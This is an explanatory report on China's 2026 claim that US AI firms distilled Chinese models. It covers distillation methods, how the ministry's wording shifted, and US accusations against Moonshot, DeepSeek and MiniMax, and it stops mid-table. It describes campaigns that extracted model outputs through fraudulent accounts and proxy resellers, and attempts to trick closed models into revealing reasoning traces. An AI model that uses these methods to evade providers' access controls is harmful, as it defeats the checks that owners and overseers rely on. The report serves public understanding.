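# China's claim that US companies train AI models on the outputs of Chinese models

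## Distillation, open-weight models and closed models

On 27 July 2026 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that many US artificial intelligence companies had distilled Chinese models, meaning that they had trained their own models on the outputs of Chinese models. The spokesperson, who named no company, was answering a question about threats by senior US officials to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. The officials were mainly concerned with Moonshot AI, which they accused of copying Anthropic's Fable model, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot had released its newest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*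 (2026) and described it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot.

Distillation is an ordinary machine learning technique in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher, until it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models, for instance to turn a large model that is expensive to run into a smaller, cheaper one. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model. It is hard to follow partly because people use "distillation" for several different practices, and a US company may have done one of them with a Chinese model without doing the others.

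### Training on the teacher's text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

To distil a teacher model from its text, a developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. The developer then removes duplicates, wrong solutions and code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student model on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. Nathan Lambert, a US researcher who builds open models, says such datasets usually contain around a million prompts. Lambert also writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. After fine-tuning, the developer still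 has a long stretch of work to do, including more filtering and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own answers.

The student's training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the teacher's text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in that answer, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before it. Each term is small when the student gave a high probability to the teacher's token. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They ran a large translation model over the training sentences, kept the best-scoring translation it found for each, and trained a small model on those translations. The small model ran ten times faster with little loss of quality. *SODA*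 (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this method the dominant approach where a developer can obtain only generated text.

Developers use the same formula to train on human writing, and the only difference is who wrote *y*. A company that trains on web pages containing a chatbot's answers therefore does the same calculation as one that deliberately requested them, which is one reason why intent and scale matter so much in the dispute.

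In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025), researchers at Microsoft trained several student models, including a Chinese one, on an American model's answers. The training data was 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, paired with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students went through it three times. Another OpenAI model graded the results. The smallest student was a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Its score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on held-out prompts from the same collection, where the teacher scored 51.7. On a different set of questions, its score fell from 45.1 to 44.8.

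### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The older and stricter meaning of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* observed that a trained model's probabilities for wrong answers contain information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained on all these probabilities learns which things resemble one another, information that the correct label alone does not contain.

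The teacher's raw scores, *z*, become probabilities through a function with an adjustable temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 this gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so that unlikely options weigh more in the student's training. For a language model the loss then compares the two models' full distributions at every position:

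$$L_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the student's distribution equals the teacher's and grows as the two distributions become less alike. A higher temperature shrinks the training signal, and the factor *T*² offsets this. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence by a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other.

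A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the difference from training on text. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the teacher answers "Canberra", and two students have the following probabilities before training (losses in natural logarithms, with *T* = 1):

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Text loss | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
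| Student A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Student B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The text loss is −log 0.40 for both students because it depends only on the probability each assigns to the token the teacher wrote. The KL divergence is lower for student B, which, like the teacher, makes Sydney five times as likely as Melbourne, while student A makes Melbourne more likely than Sydney. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the probabilities of the wrong answers have more effect on the KL divergence.

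Text does carry this information, but each answer contains little of it. If a developer asked the teacher the same question a thousand times and sampled its answers according to its probabilities, about 250 answers would be "Sydney" and 50 "Melbourne". The average loss on this text would be 1.09 for student A and 0.93 for student B, and the difference between these losses equals the difference in KL. A developer without access to the probabilities would have to buy many answers to get the same information.

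Hinton and colleagues used a test on handwritten digits to show how much a small network can learn from a large one's output probabilities. The large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data. After a single correction for how rarely it guessed 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them only from the probabilities the large network gave to 3 when shown other digits.

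### What a closed model withholds

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it can see the probability of every token at every step and can train the model further. A closed model stays on its owner's servers. Customers use it under the owner's terms through an app or an API (a connection for software), and they receive mostly text.

Some APIs used to return probabilities for a few tokens as well as the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the option, although one user could still get some probabilities from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*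 lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored" in the company's interface for programs built to OpenAI's format. Lambert's post in the Interconnects newsletter, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, concludes that the technical form of distillation is not possible through such services.

Closed services also withhold reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer and often the part a distiller wants most. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that distillers responded by trying to trick closed models into revealing the traces and by turning more often to open models, which show the full trace. This makes Chinese open-weight models attractive teachers for anyone, including Americans. The ministry's claim is therefore technically plausible, but this is not evidence about any particular company.

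A developer with the teacher's weights can compare its probabilities with the student's token by token, but this normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually do not. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) lists several recent methods for working around this mismatch. Training on the teacher's text avoids it, so a US developer running a Chinese model on its own machines might well train on its text anyway. Song and Zheng (2026), of the Chinese company Tencent, found that training on a fixed set of teacher-written answers was still the dominant practice.

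A known weakness of that practice is that the student trains only on beginnings of answers written by the teacher. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it must continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher rate each token. Those ratings are probabilities, which an open-weight teacher can supply but a typical closed one cannot. Ye and colleagues devised an alternative that works with closed teachers. They trained an additional model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that this model rated closer to the teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained this way scored 52.1, level with GPT-5-Chat, compared with 50.6 after plain training on the teacher's text.

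### Five ways to use another developer's model

The dispute conflates at least five practices. A developer can train on another model's answers or match its probabilities, as above. It can also have the other model rewrite, clean or translate documents and train on the result. Much of the content then comes from the original documents, though the wording is the model's. Lambert regards most distillation as this fairly benign kind, in which a model processes a lot of existing data to produce a small amount of good training text.

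A developer can also use the other model as a judge. The student model generates several answers, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the student to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The judge's preferences shape the student even if the student is never trained on text the judge generated.

Unlike distillation, fine-tuning released weights involves downloading the model and continuing to train it, so the new model starts with everything the old one had learned. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Cursor, a US company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model this way from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor also used "self-distillation", in which the model learned from a version of itself that had received hints about its bugs. In a description of Composer, "distillation" therefore refers to this technique rather than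 to copying Kimi's answers.

| Use of the other model | Needs its weights? | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its answers | No | No | Yes |
| Matching its full probabilities | In practice, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on data it rewrote or translated | No | No | Usually |
| Using it as a judge or source of reward | No | No | Sometimes |
| Fine-tuning its released weights | Yes | No | No |

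The narrow column follows Hinton and colleagues. Even specialists do not use this sense consistently. Only a year later, Kim and Rush applied the name to training on text. But the narrow sense is still useful. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of model ancestry by the companies Cisco and VAIL, counts formal distillation as a line of descent between two models, but not training on synthetic data (text generated by a model) alone.

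Most people in the dispute define distillation broadly. A September advisory from US security agencies, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, defines it as training a less capable model on another model's outputs. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also includes using frontier models as judges. The Chinese ministry's language is looser still. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes it in September calling distillation a practice for "mutual learning among AI models". Fine-tuning should not count as distillation when testing the claim, even if a generous reading of that phrase could include it, because building on published weights involves no training on the original model's outputs and does not require querying that model.

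### The Chinese developers

Six Chinese companies come up repeatedly in the dispute. The US advisory of 8 September named all six, according to MeriTalk, and each has released weights for at least some of its models.

DeepSeek is an independent laboratory that became famous abroad in January 2025, when it published the weights of its reasoning model R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen family, which includes many small open-weight models that researchers around the world use as student models in distillation. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including the open-weight K2.5 and K3. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series and has released the weights of versions up to at least GLM-5.2. MiniMax, which designs its models largely for programming and other work with software tools, published the weights of M1 and M2 in 2025. StepFun, a smaller laboratory, published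 the weights of Step-3 the same year.

Releasing weights also makes distillation harder for a model's developer to detect. When a customer queries Claude, Anthropic's servers record it, and the company can count the exchanges and look for suspicious accounts. A US company that downloads Kimi or Qwen can generate millions of answers on its own computers, and neither Moonshot nor Alibaba would see any of them. Both Chinese companies also sell API access, so they may have records of some American use. To learn about other use, outsiders depend on what the American developers disclose and on traces in the finished models.

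## What China's commerce ministry said in July and September 2026

The ministry made the claim twice. On 27 July, it did so in one sentence of a three-paragraph answer to a reporter and gave no source. On 9 September, a day after three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, a spokesperson repeated the claim and said that American companies' own reports disclosed the practice.

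### The July statement

In July, the spokesperson first addressed the American accusations of distillation and theft. According to MOFCOM's English text, the spokesperson said US officials were ignoring the fact that Chinese companies were releasing models at almost the same time as the leading US ones, and that some Chinese models were already ahead "in certain capabilities". The spokesperson then said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that Washington was applying a double standard.

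The ministry made the counter-claim in the second paragraph, between praise for Chinese research and a list of Americans who opposed sanctions. It said "it is understood that" many American AI companies "have distilled Chinese models" during research and training.

The Chinese for those words is 据了解. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, printed the original beside an English translation. Chinese officials and journalists routinely use the phrase to pass on information without saying where it came from, and it commits the ministry to less than "we have found" would. CSET, the Georgetown research group whose translation appeared the same day, wrote "As we understand it", although the Chinese phrase has no subject.

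The ministry did not name a company, cite a model or document, or give figures or dates. It also did not define distillation, so its claim could cover anything from training on Qwen's answers to using Kimi to score a student model's outputs.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) wrote that Beijing had accused US companies of training their models on "Chinese examples". These examples are answers that Chinese models generated. AFP's text makes this clear by quoting the ministry on distilled models and explaining distillation as training one model to mimic another's output. The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper that carried the story, used the phrase in its headline and gave the page a second title, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). Either wording could suggest that the companies had taken Chinese documents or personal records.

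### The September statement

Sinocism (2026) published the ministry's September statement in Chinese, with an English translation by ChatGPT that the newsletter edited. In it, the ministry said that US companies' reports on their model development "disclose their extensive distillation of Chinese models".

The claim was easier to check in September than in July, when the ministry gave outsiders nothing to look up. In September it referred to the technical reports and model cards (descriptions of a model's training, tests and limits) that developers publish, although it still didn't name any.

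The ministry also shifted its claim from the number of companies to the amount of distilling. In July it wrote of "many" (很多) American companies. In September it wrote only "US companies" (美企), which could mean a few or nearly all of them, and said the distilling was done "in large quantities" (大量). If one American company reported training on millions of answers from a Chinese model, that would be strong evidence for the September claim but would barely support the July one.

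The state news agency Xinhua also gave foreign readers differing versions. Its July report in English, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), kept the word "many". Its September report in English had only "Some U.S. enterprises" and did not mention the development reports, so its readers could not tell that there were reports to check. Xinhua's Russian report, *Китай решительно выступает против необоснованных обвинений США в адрес китайских компаний* (2026), stayed closer to the Chinese and mentioned the development reports.

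| Version | Which US companies | Basis for the claim | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, Chinese original | "many" | "it is understood" | none given |
| July, ministry's English | "many" | "It is understood that" | none given |
| July, CSET | "many" | "As we understand it" | none given |
| July, Xinhua in English | "many" | "It is understood that" | none given |
| September, Chinese original | "US companies" | the companies' development reports | extensive distillation |
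| September, Xinhua in English | "some" | the companies "have disclosed" it | "a large number of Chinese models" |
| September, Xinhua in Russian | "American companies" | the companies' reports | distillation in large quantities |

The ministry also became bolder in how it described distillation. In July it said that some large US multinationals considered the technique widely used. In September the ministry itself called distillation a common practice and a neutral technical method. It also criticised the terms on which US companies offer their models and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

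Neither statement includes a request that American companies stop distilling Chinese models. In September, the ministry described their access to Chinese open-source models as something China encourages and as helpful to their research. It treated American distillation as normal conduct rather than an injury to China, and its argument about double standards depends on this.

### Whether the denial and the counter-claim are consistent

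In the introduction to its translation, CSET wrote that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

The ministry's wording is a little more careful than that. In the Chinese text, it objects to officials who accuse Chinese companies of "relying on" (依靠) distillation. CSET and Sinocism both translated the word, but the ministry's own English version omits it. In the July statement, the ministry does not deny that Chinese companies have trained models on American models' answers. Moonshot's denial was similar. The company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original improvements to its underlying architecture, according to *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. That claim does not rule out K3 having been trained on the outputs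 of another company's model.

By September the ministry had moved further from a plain denial. It rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation but said that model companies around the world all use the technique, which on its face includes Chinese ones. It also complained of American threats over Chinese companies' distillation, without the "so-called" it had put before "distillation" in July. The omission may only be loose drafting, but the September statement reads more like a dispute over the scale and name of the practice than a denial that it happens.

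These positions are compatible. Distillation may be common, and Chinese companies may do it, without any of them having distilled American models on the scale or by the methods that Washington alleges. The charge of a double standard is harder to reconcile with them. If no Chinese company distilled a US model, the American accusation is false. Washington applies a double standard only if companies in both countries did much the same thing and it punishes just one group for it.

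The ministry is in effect arguing that Chinese companies did not distil US models, and that if they did, US companies did the same to Chinese models. It is legitimate to argue both, but the more ordinary the ministry makes distillation sound, the harder it is to believe that Chinese companies refrained from using the strongest models available. The comparison also holds only if the two kinds of copying are alike, which depends partly on what each model's owner permitted.

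Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 9 September that Chinese AI was the result of technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. This is somewhat at odds with the commerce ministry's description of models learning from one another, although the July statement had mentioned both self-reliance and "open cooperation".

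### Release dates and Kimi K3's test results

The ministry did not say which Chinese models it meant when it spoke of close release dates and leading abilities. Kimi K3 is the obvious candidate, because US officials were accusing its developer and because the only ability the ministry mentioned was front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website or app that users see.

The ministry was right about the dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago".

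The ministry did not explain why the 37-day interval matters, but its reasoning is presumably that nobody could copy a leading model so quickly. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Moonshot can hardly have trained all of it in that time. But fine-tuning on another model's answers is a late and much smaller step, and five weeks could be enough for it. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models. The short interval is therefore good evidence that K3 as a whole is not a copy of Fable 5, but it is little help in judging whether Moonshot used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training.

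K3 did lead the front-end coding ranking that the company Arena compiles from human votes. Arena shows developers two models' attempts at the same task, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. K3 scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives the same scores, and gives 16 July as the date K3 took first place.

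The scores follow the Elo system familiar from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. For K3 against Fable 5 the gap is 48 points:

$$P(\text{K3 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-48/400}} \approx 0.57$$

Developers would therefore prefer K3's work in about 57% of comparisons with Fable 5 and about 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead is clear but not large, and Arena's launch-day score was preliminary.

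K3 was well behind on other tests. The Decoder also reported its accuracy on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, as measured by the research group Epoch AI. Four days before the ministry's statement, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study that used two tests of K3's hacking abilities. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each one, up to running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

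| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5), 1,618 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
| ExploitBench, attacker's code run | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was still the strongest open-weight model the two institutes compared. It scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous open-weight leader, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the gap reflects the models' maximum capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

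None of this contradicts the ministry's English text, in which the ministry claims a lead only in "certain capabilities". It does count against a broader claim, which readers could easily take from CSET's translation, where some Chinese models have "world-leading capabilities".

The ministry's counter-claim on 27 July was about distillation that had already happened, so any American company that had distilled a Chinese model by then had almost certainly used one older than K3. Moonshot had opened K3 to users only on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. K3's results gave American companies a reason to use it for front-end work, since a developer gains most from a teacher that is better than its own model at something. But K3's predecessor had ranked 18th on the same Arena leaderboard, so any company that distilled an older Chinese model probably did so for other reasons,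 such as price, freely available weights and visible reasoning traces.

### The two industry letters

The ministry called two groups of Americans as witnesses: nearly 200 startups, and some large multinationals that it did not name.

The startups wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 22 July through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and send their money to Anthropic. The signatories included the investment firm Y Combinator and the Swiss privacy company Proton.

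The ministry summarised the letter fairly when it said that the startups wanted to keep access to Chinese models and feared for US competitiveness. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* describes the appeal similarly. The ministry went further when it cited the letter as evidence that US industry opposed sanctions on Chinese companies. The letter's request for targeted measures leaves room for action against a company that has broken the law. Sanctions and access do overlap, because putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organisations, would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

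The multinationals' view most likely comes from Nvidia's public letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell, along with investors, non-profits and Arena, the company behind the coding leaderboard. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

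The ministry attributed to these companies the opinions that distillation is a widely used technique and that US companies should be free to use Chinese open-source models. Only the first is in the letter, almost word for word. The words "China" and "Chinese" do not appear there. The signatories defend open-weight models in general, for the sake of American leadership, and warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

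The ministry also left out the sentences after the defence of distillation, in which the signatories contrast it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They say such efforts "raise legitimate concerns" and warrant targeted legal and commercial remedies. US officials were drawing a similar distinction against Moonshot.

The ministry's reading has some basis, though. Chinese companies made many of the best open-weight models, and Willison took the letter as an attempt to prevent the government from banning or limiting such models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, a newsletter for Fortune, Forlini (2026) also took the letter to be about Chinese models, and questioned whether the companies meant it. The ministry presented what many people thought the signatories wanted as something they had written.

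The letters are weaker evidence for the counter-claim. The multinationals wrote that distillation was common but did not say whose models they had distilled. According to The Next Web, the startups wanted to build on Chinese models, which can mean running them or fine-tuning their weights without training anything on their outputs. American dependence on Chinese models makes the ministry's claim more plausible, but neither group admitted in its letter to training on those models' outputs.

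### How the press and commentators read the claim

News agencies led with different parts of the ministry's July remarks. AFP led with the accusation against American companies, while Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026) led with "AI hegemonism" and the threat of countermeasures. A shorter Reuters report, which Asharq Al-Awsat published as *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, quoted the sentence about distilled Chinese models without "It is understood that", a phrase AFP kept. The omission made the ministry sound more certain than it had been.

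DW's headline used the verb 反控, to counter-accuse. This describes the politics well but is slightly inaccurate about the text, since an accuser normally alleges a wrong and the ministry was arguing that distillation is not one. Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, came closer to the ministry's logic in September. His *Deflation over for now; MOFCOM responds to US distillation advisory* (2026) summarised the ministry as saying that US laboratories "do plenty of it too", and noted that the ministry cited the laboratories' own model reports. Others treated the counter-claim as secondary. The Associated Press (2026) wrote that China "hit back", while China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026), summarising the South China Morning Post, focused on the threat of retaliation.

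Chinese state media repeated the claim without adding evidence. In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that Washington had deliberately avoided discussing similar practices by American companies. They supported this with the ministry's July sentence. They named no American company and did not use the ministry's September point about development reports, though their article appeared the same day. They also complained that the US agencies had offered no evidence for their own accusations.

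AFP's and DW's July reports contain no American reply to the counter-claim, but the US position of the previous week already provided a basis for one. Kratsios had called distillation that makes smaller and more efficient models legitimate and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of proprietary American technology. In Axios's interpretation of the policy, fraudulent accounts, evasion of access controls and breaches of a company's terms put distillation in the condemned category. An American company that downloads a Chinese model and trains on its answers openly, within its licence, would be doing the legitimate kind. US officials could therefore accept everything the ministry said about American companies and still deny applying a double standard.

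## The American accusations that China was answering

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). During 2026 the White House, the State Department and the security agencies took up American companies' complaint, and the number of accused Chinese companies grew to six. Most of the evidence is records of who queried American models, and outsiders cannot see those records.

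### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in February

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

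The passages of the OpenAI memo quoted in the press contain no count of accounts or queries. Reuters and Bloomberg each reported having seen the memo, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI had released it publicly. Whether or not the memo was public, its readers would need OpenAI's account records to confirm the company's conclusions. OpenAI was also making a political case. In written testimony for a committee hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood cited the document as a letter on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

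The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic published the most detailed company account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

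| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | work with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request data matching public profiles of senior staff |
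| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents | request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are well short of the roughly one million prompts that Lambert gives as a usual size for a distillation dataset. Anthropic said that in some of them DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, rather than write answers to copy. Such grading counts as distillation only under a broad definition.

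Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic's case therefore depends on what the accounts had in common, including payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few abilities. Anthropic said it was highly confident in each attribution. But it also said that the resellers supplying the laboratories mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and it did not explain how it separated the two when counting. It did not give an error rate for its detection systems either.

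Anthropic published the totals, the abilities each company sought, one approximate example of a prompt and a general description of its grounds for attribution, but withheld the logs, the account records and the names of the researchers. It was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", and said that some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A few American organisations could therefore check parts of the account, but journalists and academics could not. The three accused companies could have checked it against their own records, but TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none had responded publicly when the article was published.

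Even complete logs would not show whether a customer trained a model on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's servers record only the requests and the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Moonshot engineer who used it to fix a bug would break Anthropic's rules without distilling anything. Anthropic inferred training from the volume and repetitiveness of the prompts. Its evidence is strongest for MiniMax, whose campaign it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits distillation well, though ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models.

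Both companies have a stake in the dispute because they compete with the laboratories they accused, whose models are often much cheaper. Anthropic also supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it used the report to defend them, arguing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The report's counts measure how much the laboratories asked for, not how much the answers improved their models, so they do not establish that claim.

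### From the White House memo to the charge about Fable

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the accusation in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes him blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, Kratsios wrote about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for extracting proprietary information from models.

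Anthropic had published a similar figure for the number of accounts two months earlier, and Kratsios may have been repeating it. If so, the memo gave the accusation official backing without adding evidence. He also promised that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify such activity, which suggests the government still depended on the companies' monitoring. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a commentary that treated the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls and attributed it to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

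The State Department followed a day later with a cable to its diplomatic posts. Reuters saw the cable, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The department told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments and mentioned a separate message for Beijing. The cable was meant partly to "warn of the risks" of using models distilled from American ones, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. The department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Anthropic had named the same three companies, so the cable may not be independent confirmation either. The cable was internal, so most people could read only the parts that Reuters quoted.

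The charge that prompted the commerce ministry's July statement was much more specific. Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He named the teacher model, the student model and the company, which the ministry never did. But his "we have information" doesn't identify a source, and neither does the ministry's "it is understood that". Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar claims that week, but they all belong to the same administration, so their claims don't count as separate sources.

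Kratsios also accused Moonshot of accessing banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. That would breach export controls, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious. He told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs. He was talking about his own company's models, and OpenAI would have no records of queries to Fable, so his remark is not evidence against Kratsios's charge. OpenAI had good reason to accuse a competitor and had done so before, but it would not accuse Moonshot within a week of K3's release. His remark also shows that attribution takes time even for a company with its own logs.

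### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

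The advisory was far more detailed than the government's earlier statements. The table combines accounts from CyberScoop, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | American models | Alleged use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
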